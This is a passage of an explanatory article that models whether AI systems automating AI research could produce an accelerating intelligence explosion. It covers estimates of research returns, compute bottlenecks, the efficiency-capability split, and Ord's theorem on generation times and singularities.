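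Calculating *r* from this also requires an assumption about how fast research effort grew. If effort doubled every 12 months, the simple ratio is about 1.3. If it doubled every 10 months, as OpenAI's staff did from 2022 to 2025, the ratio is 1.1, and if it doubled every 6 months, 0.7. All three ratios exclude gains from post-training and are not corrected for growing compute.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a better model helps researchers now, measuring capability with Epoch AI's benchmark index. In their model, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, without more people or compute, if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the gain per point has averaged about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they find that it has been rising recently.

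By this estimate, the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain acceleration. This is consistent with an *r* above 1, because *r* describes a company where AI does all the research. While people still do part of the work, doubling the AI workforce less than doubles the total, so the feedback is weaker. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain.

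AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AIs that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first two would allow a much better estimate of *r*, and the third would show how far today's feedback is from what full automation would produce.

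The writer and technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expresses the loop's strength using the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate implies a much smaller shortfall. Naam expects very rapid progress but sees steeply diminishing returns, since companies have had to spend exponentially more to keep up the pace. As ideas get harder to find, they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

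Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That only somewhat weakens this part of the argument, because the estimate for all developers was lower and the spread of automation could explain a temporary acceleration.

Another objection is that the apparent steepness of diminishing returns depends on how progress is measured. In the Stockfish data, each doubling of the program's efficiency adds about 99 Elo points, so exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line in Elo. If the program started at 3,000 points, its rating would have risen by only 2 or 3 percent a year. Dividing that by the 23 percent annual growth in testing gives an *r* of about 0.1. Using efficiency growth instead gives 2.4 for the same programming work.

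Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a scale where exponential growth in research effort eventually produces exponential growth in output. That rules out Elo here, but more than one scale still qualifies. If efficiency grows exponentially, so does its square, and using the square doubles *r*. Davidson and Houlden in effect use the square, because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software.

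The relevant scale for a takeoff is one on which doubling software doubles research labour, because only on that scale does an *r* of 1 mark the boundary between shrinking and lengthening doubling times. A graph of benchmark scores against spending can't show where that boundary lies. If each extra index point costs ten times as much as the last, returns look very poor, but they could still be high enough to shrink doubling times if each point also made AI systems far more than ten times as productive at research. The 15 percent threshold avoids part of this problem because it is based on how much research productivity rises with each point. Naam's larger shortfall is a serious challenge to the extent that it also measures research productivity. The rising cost of better scores is much weaker evidence on its own.

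## Fixed compute and tasks that only people can do

In the model behind the doubling-time ratio, doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up research by the same proportion. With the parallel-labour exponent at 0.3, the gain is 23 percent whether a company goes from a thousand researchers to two thousand or from a billion to two billion. The gain can't stay constant if researchers depend on something that doesn't grow with their numbers. Each doubling of labour would then add less speed than the last, and doubling times that had been shrinking would start to lengthen. A shortage of compute for experiments could have this effect, and so could research tasks that only people can do.

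### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its compute per researcher by *σ* percent. Labour and compute are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

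The usual formula for combining labour *L* and compute *C* into research input *R*, here with equal weights, is

*R* = (½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*C*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

As *σ* approaches 1, this becomes Davidson and Houlden's formula, *R* = √(*LC*). When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, so *R* can never exceed 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup> times *C*. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, the highest value in the range for *σ* is 0.83. At that value, *ρ* is about −0.2 and the cap is about 2<sup>5</sup>, or roughly 30 times the starting level.

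The table shows how much research input rises when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| Elasticity *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 23 | about 500,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no cap |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no cap |

With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives almost the same result as an elasticity of 1. The difference becomes large only when labour has grown a thousandfold or more, an increase no AI company has yet experienced. At an elasticity of 0.95, the cap is so high that software would probably reach its own limits long before fixed compute limited what more labour could add.

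These figures assume that the pace of progress is proportional to research input. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.6 for duplicated work, a 32-fold cap on research input becomes an eightfold cap on the pace.

Doubling times start to lengthen well before the cap. If *σ* is 0.83, labour's share of research input falls from a half to a third after five doublings of labour and to a fifth after ten. With Davidson and Houlden's other median values, each doubling at first takes 97 percent as long as the one before, but doubling times stop shrinking after two or three doublings. If the returns to research, *r*, start at 2.4 instead of 1.2, doubling times keep shrinking for almost ten doublings. In both cases, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing to research input, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

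This calculation also assumes that labour and compute have equal shares when the takeoff begins. If their shares were equal before AI replaced the human researchers, the 900-fold increase in labour at full automation would multiply research input by about 10 instead of 30. Labour's share would already have fallen to a fifth by the start of the takeoff, and with the median values, doubling times would lengthen from the first day. A low elasticity therefore reduces the initial speed-up as well as the later acceleration.

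### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Until 2025, the main evidence on this elasticity came from machinery and workers in manufacturing plants, which may have little in common with AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, instead uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

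The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If compute and labour were complements, the share spent on staff would have grown instead, because staff would have been the scarce input. Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

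A second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes useful experiments must be close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if experiments and labour were complements. This version estimates *σ* at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

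The two results have opposite implications for a takeoff on fixed hardware. If *σ* is above 1, AI labour can eventually substitute for compute, and doubling times shrink whenever *λ*, the exponent for duplicated work, is larger than *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With Davidson and Houlden's medians of 0.6 for *λ* and 0.25 for *β*, each doubling would eventually take 22 percent less time than the last if *σ* is above 1, and 19 percent more if it is below 1. With *σ* below 1, acceleration could continue only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case a constant number of human researchers could also produce an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

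Whitfill and Wu have said that they would choose the version based on experiments if they had to pick one. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of leading models should not have changed the result. But this version depends more on their weakest data. They had one figure for how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

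The assumption also creates a tension within the model. If the number of experiments never rose and extra staff could not make up for that, research input did not grow. Yet algorithms kept improving at a fairly steady exponential rate, which is possible in the model only if ideas did not get harder to find. That would be unusual compared with other fields.

The estimate based on raw compute depends on which data are used and how compute prices are calculated. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020. It falls to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research input at about 300 times its starting level. The estimate based on experiments stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in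 every check, but the checks all rely on the doubtful assumption about research compute.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they propose randomised experiments, but they also suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would have to be very precise to distinguish between values of *σ*, because with equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the researchers alone raises research input by 33 percent if *σ* is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1, and by 47 percent if it is 2.58.

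### Davidson's replies

Davidson's main reply to the idea of a hard cap is that better software can allow more experiments as well as more labour. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train and run models, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on some of its chips and twice as many experiments on the rest. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither limits the other even if *σ* is zero.

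Whitfill and Wu accepted this reasoning for the version based on raw compute. It also implies that they had understated how much cheaper useful compute had become, and correcting this should bring their estimate of 2.58 closer to 1. They then considered the case where software for running experiments and software for running AI researchers improve at different rates. If labour and experiments are complements, the slower of the two limits overall progress, so sustained acceleration requires high enough returns in both.

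The rates could well differ, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers mostly use compute to run existing models. For example, training a small model to imitate a large one reduces the compute needed for AI labour but not for a large training experiment.

The reply is also weaker if experiments have to keep up with the leading models. When algorithms improve, a company can train a more capable model with the same compute. An experiment on models at that new level uses as much compute as before, so the company can run only as many experiments as before. Davidson answers that a company could hold capability constant for a while and train models with less and less compute, which would let it run more experiments. But the company would give up gains in capability, and without the adjustment for those gains, Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* would be half as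 large. Holding capability constant might therefore allow more experiments but still leave the returns too low for doubling times to shrink.

Another objection is that the estimates treat all labour as the same. AI companies could hire more people, but they could not hire people who think 30 times as fast or have far better judgement about which experiments to run. Their past hiring is therefore weak evidence about whether such researchers could manage with less compute.

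*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, gives some direct evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 made better use of experimental compute when it spent more time thinking. In one setting, the model had to keep thinking during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It was then 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent. On fixed hardware, extra thinking competes with experiments for the same chips, so a gain of this size might not make up for the compute that the thinking uses.

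The improvement from one model to the next may matter more. *TasteVal* equates the 1.38-fold gain with 1.4 months of progress, which implies that AI systems' efficiency with experimental compute has been doubling about every three months. If that continued during a takeoff, AI systems would get 16 times as much out of a fixed stock of compute after a year. The trend would probably slow at some point, because good judgement can avoid wasted experiments but can't replace the ones needed to show whether a method works at full scale.

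Companies are already shifting compute towards AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed. That seems right, because the arguments against a hard cap are fairly strong, but none shows that *σ* is as high as 1, the value Davidson and Houlden assume.

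### Efficiency and capability

Even with plenty of compute for experiments, AI systems may be unable to do some of the work. Most models of a takeoff begin after full automation and so leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, starts its model while people still do part of the research and holds the numbers of people and chips constant.

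Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the useful work AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. If a new model writes better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability, because AI could already write code.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so more work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. This limits the amount of research in two ways.

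- The tasks that AI can't do limit research even if AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do half of the tasks, research output can reach at most about 6 times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times, because the people can all concentrate on the remaining tenth.
- The total supply of labour limits research even if AI can do almost everything. If AI systems provide nine times as much labour as the people do, output can reach at most 10 times its original level.

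Greater capability raises the limit set by tasks that only people can do, and greater efficiency raises the limit set by the supply of AI labour. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks faster but then have to wait for people to finish theirs. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest part of a process increasingly determines the speed of the whole. If only capability improves, a company has the same amount of AI labour to spread over more tasks.

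For each kind of progress, Tadepalli defines a return that corresponds to *r*. Efficiency returns, *r*<sub>E</sub>, count doublings of efficiency, and capability returns, *r*<sub>C</sub>, count doublings of the limit from human tasks. In symbols,

*r*<sub>E</sub> = *λη*/*β* and *r*<sub>C</sub> = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*).

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by *η* percent and the share of human-only tasks falls by *μ* percent. The lower of *η* and *μ* eventually determines how strongly progress accelerates, so both must be above 1 for the acceleration to last.

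In the model, progress can accelerate without end if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough, even though that share never reaches zero. A company could therefore enter a self-sustaining acceleration while people were still doing essential work.

### Estimates of the two returns

Tadepalli calculates efficiency returns with the usual ratio of growth rates. As a proxy for research effort, he uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have been doubling about every ten months. He measures efficiency with a weighted average of four measurements, shown here with the returns each would give on its own.

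| Measurement | Weight | Efficiency doubles every | Returns *r*<sub>E</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score | 1/2 | 7 months | 1.36 |
| Compute for pre-training language models | 1/6 | 8.4 months | 1.15 |
| Compute for image recognition | 1/6 | 9 months | 1.07 |
| Pre-training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | about 8 years | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 9 months | 1.07 |

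The compute needed to run AI models is the measure closest to the quantity used in the takeoff model, since it determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of chips. But the estimate comes from a few open models over about a year and a half. The lowest figure comes from the experiments comparing transformers with older network designs, and it excludes every improvement whose value grows with the size of the model. If that figure were dropped and its weight split equally between the other two pre-training and image recognition figures, the average would give returns of about 1.24.

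The estimate of returns also depends on what counts as research effort. If compute for experiments were included, effort would have grown faster, and the same efficiency figure would give returns of only 0.80. A cut of about 6 percent would bring the central estimate down to the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to increases in training compute, which would stop in a takeoff.

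To convert longer time horizons into automated work, he needs to know how much research consists of long tasks. Using tasks that METR has timed people doing, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work it could not do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45. At that rate, doubling all past research effort would cut the share of human-only tasks to about 40 percent of its former size.

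The estimate rests on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. When he includes tasks longer than one hour, the share of remaining work that AI takes over at each doubling falls to about 30 percent, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting the elasticity between tasks at zero instead of 0.61 would have a similar effect, and both changes together would reduce the returns to about 0.5. The method also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, but some short research tasks may require judgement that AI lacks.

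Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations that draw each input from a range of plausible values. The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only efficiency returns too low | 37% |
| Only capability returns too low | 7% |
| Both too low | 7% |

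Efficiency returns are above 1 in 56 percent of simulations and capability returns in 85 percent, so looking at either alone would make a takeoff seem more likely. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

Efficiency progress is the kind more likely to run short, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. Knowing its true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. Acceleration never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

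With the parallel-labour exponent at 0.3, the central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency would make each doubling about 1 percent shorter than the last. The low end of the interval would make each doubling 29 percent longer than the last, and the high end would make it 12 percent shorter.

All of these results leave out compute for training and experiments. The model uses chips only to run AI researchers, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu study can't appear. Adding it would lower the share of simulations with a self-sustaining acceleration, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need. But the model also counts superhuman research judgement only as higher efficiency on a task, so it may miss an acceleration driven by AI systems that choose much better research directions than any person could. It is also unsuited to the period after full automation, when no human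 tasks remain to slow research.

### Accelerations that fade

A bottleneck may appear only after doubling times have been shrinking for a while. Cunningham and colleagues apply their test for self-sustaining acceleration at a particular moment, so an acceleration that passes it can still fail it later.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is good at improving some parts of model training but not others. Suppose two parts of a training run each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI halves the compute needed for that part three times, the whole run becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part came to need no compute, the run would be only twice as efficient as at the start. They think such "growth spurts" are likely. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing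 new kinds of networks.

In a METR note of July 2026, Cunningham and Whitfill list other reasons why an acceleration might not last. Companies could run short of data, training compute, compute for running AI systems, or experiments. AI could also become very good at research and development without improving as much at other work. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

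Compute may not stay fixed either. More capable AI can earn money to buy more chips, which can support both experiments and AI labour. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study feedback between different technologies and the wider economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Cunningham and colleagues use its method to work out when several feedback loops can together sustain an acceleration, even if none could alone.

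Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises the speed of its own progress by 0.6 percent and the speed of the other's progress by 0.5 percent. If only software improves, the speed of its progress rises by a smaller percentage than its level, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If both improve by 1 percent, the speed of progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so their doubling times shorten. With more than two technologies, the test is whether the table of all these effects has a dominant eigenvalue above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the loops reinforce one another overall.

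Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software loop alone is too weak today, so loops through revenue, chips and data would have to make up the difference. They expect these economic loops to be slower, so a company whose software was doubling every few weeks would have to go through many doublings with roughly the chips it already had.

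## The time one round of improvement takes

AI improves in rounds. Researchers design a better system, the company trains it, and research speeds up only when the new system goes into use. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one generation and the next. The equations behind the doubling-time ratio instead treat software as improving continuously, with every gain speeding up research at once.

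Every feedback loop has some delay, but it is often too short to matter. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps that short are hard to hear, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. But a round of AI improvement can take months, which is long compared with the doubling times forecast for a takeoff.

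### Generation time and doubling time

The generation time is how long a round takes, whatever the round achieves. The doubling time also depends on the size of the gain:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(gain per round).

The logarithm is the number of doublings in the gain, so a three-month round with an eightfold gain and a one-month round with a twofold gain both give a doubling time of one month. This doubling time is an average, because the AI in use stays the same until its replacement is ready.

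By this formula, if every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, each run would have to deliver eight doublings, a 256-fold gain, to match the 11-day first doubling in Davidson and Houlden's median case. The AI systems doing the research would have to find all those improvements without getting any better themselves in the meantime. So a takeoff this fast needs much shorter training runs, or a lot of progress that doesn't require retraining.

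The doubling time can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round brings a larger gain. Which of these happens makes little difference for the next few doublings, but only shorter rounds can produce a singularity.

### Ord's singularity theorem

Ord assumes that each round takes some time and raises AI capability by a finite amount. His theorem says that capability has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

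- The generation times have a finite sum.
- The gains have an infinite sum, so that capability eventually passes every finite level.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never rises beyond a certain level, however many rounds there are. But if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

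Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition because it lets infinitely many steps fit into a finite period. As with doubling times, the condition isn't met if the time per step falls as 1/*n*, but 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> is just fast enough.

Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord compares two loops, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose capability starts at 1 and the first round takes a month in both.

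In one loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Over the first three rounds, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048. This loop never reaches a singularity, even though capability has doubled more than 2,000 times by the end of the fourth round, after about two months.

In the other loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> months and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This loop reaches a singularity after about 100 months, but one month earlier, capability is only about 460 times its starting level, or fewer than nine doublings. Over the first eight years, the loop without a singularity makes far more progress.

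The theorem implies that a takeoff with a minimum generation time cannot reach infinite capability in finite time. If every round takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 rounds fit into a year. Capability may still become enormous. Ord notes that it grows as a double exponential if each round adds the square of the current level. If each round adds *e* to the power of the current level, it grows as a tower of exponentials, with one more exponential added each round.

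This result also holds if capability rises continuously rather than in jumps. Ord considers a continuous equation with a delay, in which the speed of progress today depends on how capable AI was a fixed time *T* ago. During any period of length *T*, the speed depends only on capability levels that AI reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so capability can't become infinite during that period or, by the same reasoning, during any later one.

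In continuous equations, only a narrow range of growth laws gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. If rounds of improvement have a minimum length, super-exponential growth never produces a singularity, and Ord calls this kind of growth "the default". His argument assumes that generation times can't fall to zero. He offers no measurements to support this, but it is very likely true, since training and testing a system always take some time.

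### Why the two tests agree

Ord's theorem and the earlier rule about doubling times are both correct, though they may seem to conflict. Under that rule, a model has a singularity if its doubling times have a finite sum, but this test is easy to misapply. Ord warns that doubling times can fall rapidly towards zero without producing a singularity, and that only the generation time can settle the question.

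Suppose capability starts at 2 and squares in every round, and every round takes one month.

| Round | Capability at the end | Doublings in the round | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 month |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 1/2 month |
| 3 | 256 | 4 | 1/4 month |
| 4 | 65,536 | 8 | 1/8 month |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 16 | 1/16 month |

The doubling time halves from each round to the next, but capability is still finite at the end of the fifth round, after five months. The doubling times in the last column add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 months. This sum resembles Solomonoff's series, but it does not mean that a singularity occurs after two months.

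Counting each round's doubling time only once gives the wrong total, because later rounds contain more than one doubling. The first round has one doubling that takes a month, the second has two that take half a month each, the third has four that take a quarter of a month each, and so on. Each round therefore takes a month, and there are infinitely many rounds, so the total time is infinite.

Numbering the doublings instead of the rounds gives the same answer. The *k*th doubling takes between 1/*k* and 2/*k* months, so doubling times fall only about as fast as the terms of the harmonic series, and their sum is likewise infinite. The growth is doubly exponential, as it is under the continuous law *A*·log(*A*).

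The doubling-time ratio, *q*, therefore has to compare one doubling with the next. In this example, *q* is close to 1 after the first few rounds and gets closer with every round. A company that measured its doubling time once per model generation, and saw it halve each time, might wrongly conclude that *q* was one half.

### How long today's rounds take

AI research contains many feedback loops, and their lengths range from seconds to decades.

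| Improvement | Length of one round | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the scaffolding around a model | seconds | Ord |
| Fine-tuning a model | days to months | Forethought |
| Designing better pre-training | months | Ord |
| Training a new leading model | about three months | Forethought |
| Bringing new chip technology into use | many months | Forethought |
| Building a chip factory | years | Forethought |
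| Replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology | decades | Ord |

The last row refers to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the smallest features on a chip.

The shortest loops can't drive a takeoff by themselves, because each improves only a small part of the system. Ord imagines an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding while the model inside stays the same. The agent might find some useful changes, but he thinks it would soon run out of them.

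Each round of improvement could take longer for a while. Forethought expects companies to work first on improvements with the shortest delays, especially those made after training, and to move to slower ones as the quick ones run out. But companies would also try to speed up the slower ones, so the average time per round could rise or fall.

In early 2025, a leading model took about three months to train, but one to two years passed between one leading model and the next, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson. Most of each round therefore went on work other than training, and AI researchers could speed up that work without any change to training.

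The length of a training run is also partly a choice. Eth and Davidson describe it as a compromise between finishing early and other considerations, such as the price of compute and how fast that price is likely to change. In a takeoff, a model that took months to train might be out of date when it was finished, so companies would have a strong reason to shorten their training runs.

These figures are round numbers, and most are not backed by measurements. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He is most interested in pre-training and the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

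### Spending part of each gain on shorter training

If training always took three months, it would eventually limit any takeoff. Eth and Davidson argue that training can get shorter, because better algorithms reduce the compute a run requires. Suppose training runs take two months and efficiency then improves 30-fold. A company could use a factor of 3 to cut training to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If every run is shorter than the last, training times can approach zero. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an accelerating takeoff rather than prevent it.

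They also mention that this could fail because the returns to research may be too low to both shorten training and keep progress accelerating. Efficiency gains that a company uses to train faster don't make its AI researchers any better.

In his note, Davidson estimates the size of the delay by dividing each round into two steps, improving the software and retraining the AI. To double the overall pace, a company has to do both in half the time. Suppose software must double *N* times before the software step goes twice as fast. The company then needs one more doubling so that it can train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half as long on the same chips. The pace of progress therefore doubles every *N* + 1 software doublings instead of every *N*.

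Retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios. With Davidson's rough estimate of 5 for *N*, it raises the number of software doublings needed to 6, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In a much more aggressive case, in which the pace would have doubled with every software doubling, retraining raises the number needed from one to two.

Davidson and Houlden build this argument into a variant of their model. The acceleration exponent, *m*, equals 1/*N*, so replacing *N* with *N* + 1 gives

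new exponent = 1/(*N* + 1) = *m*/(1 + *m*).

An exponent of 0.18, their rough median for a takeoff that accelerates, falls to about 0.15.

If progress is slowing down, a company can instead use longer training runs as the pace falls, and the extra training can make its models more capable. Retraining therefore makes the slowdown more gradual too. The formula *m*/(1 + |*m*|) covers both speedups and slowdowns, where |*m*| is the absolute value of *m*.

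The published derivation is confusing because it changes sign partway through. Davidson and Houlden write the exponent for the doubling time as *p*(1/*r* − 1), set it equal to 1/*N*, and describe it as positive when progress accelerates. But when *r* is above 1, it equals −*m*, which is negative. Their intermediate formula would turn −0.18 into −0.22, making retraining seem to speed up the acceleration. Their final formula has an absolute value in the denominator and correctly gives −0.15.

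The next table applies the correction to several cases. In each, the first doubling takes 0.375 months and there is no ceiling on software. The correction doesn't change the first doubling because Davidson and Houlden already allow for training time in their estimate of the initial speed-up.

| Case | Exponent *m* | Ratio *q* | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns *r* of 1.2 | 0.05 → 0.048 | 0.966 → 0.968 | 11.0 → 11.5 months |
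| Returns *r* of 2.5 | 0.18 → 0.15 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 3.2 → 3.7 months |
| Pace doubles with each software doubling | 1 → 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 1.3 months |
| Returns *r* of 0.6 | −0.2 → −0.17 | 1.15 → 1.12 | never |

The correction never changes the sign of *m*, so retraining can't turn shrinking doubling times into lengthening ones. It also makes little difference to the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

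The variant may understate how much software progress shorter training uses up. Halving the training time uses up one doubling of training efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden elsewhere count as two software doublings. On that conversion, the pace would double every *N* + 2 software doublings. With an *r* of 2.5, the exponent would fall to about 0.13 and the singularity would arrive after 4.3 months. The delay would roughly double, but only to about a month.

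The argument also depends on how well companies can divide up the work of training. A run that needs half as many calculations finishes in half the time only if the chips stay as busy as before. If some steps have to follow one another, the run may take longer, and Davidson says the delay to the takeoff could be much greater. But his calculation assumes that software research stops while a model trains. A real company would continue the research, which would reduce the delay.

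Davidson and Houlden's variant has a singularity because it sets no minimum training time. Each time the pace doubles, training time halves, so the number of doublings in a round stays constant while the length of a round shrinks towards zero. This satisfies Ord's condition on generation times, but Ord expects training times to reach a minimum in practice.

The longer the minimum training time, the sooner it would matter. With the exponent at 0.15, training time would fall from 100 days to ten after about 22 software doublings, a gain of roughly four million-fold, and to one day after about 44 doublings, a gain of more than ten trillion-fold. A ten-day minimum could therefore interrupt a large takeoff partway through, but software might well reach its own limits before a one-day minimum had any effect.

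### If training is still slow when the takeoff begins

The 20 percent figure is based on the assumption that companies have been shortening their training runs as progress gradually sped up. Davidson also considers a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while training still takes about three months.

In this model, a company has just spent 100 days training the first system that can do all AI research. It then divides the same amount of compute equally between finding better algorithms and continuing to train the system. The system's research productivity grows in proportion to its total training, measured by how much compute the original algorithms would have needed to match it. With better algorithms, each new day of training adds more to this total, but at first there are few new days compared with the original 100. After 60 days, the total has risen by only about 60 percent.

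Davidson compares this with a model in which AI researchers benefit from every discovery immediately. The table shows how long each version takes to reach a singularity, which he uses as a stand-in for the end of the takeoff. He also ran the model with a first training run of 30 days.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
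| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

A takeoff that starts with 100-day training runs lasts more than three times as long as one without retraining, and one that starts with 30-day runs lasts two to two and a half times as long. Davidson concludes from these results that a takeoff is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes three months when the takeoff begins. A faster takeoff becomes much more plausible if companies have already cut training to a month or less, or if they can make large gains without retraining.

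The comparison exaggerates the effect of waiting for training, because the company spends all of its compute on research in the version without retraining and only half in the version with it. Some of the delay comes from doing less research. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods.

Still, the two calculations suggest that retraining should matter less if automation arrives gradually, because companies then have time and reason to shorten their training runs. METR's evidence that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast by October 2026 suggests that automation is arriving gradually. It doesn't show whether training runs have become shorter, which Ord's proposed reports would reveal.

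### When rounds stop getting shorter

Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth depends on what each round adds. If every round adds the same amount, capability rises in a straight line. If every round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible, and he describes a takeoff of this kind in four phases:

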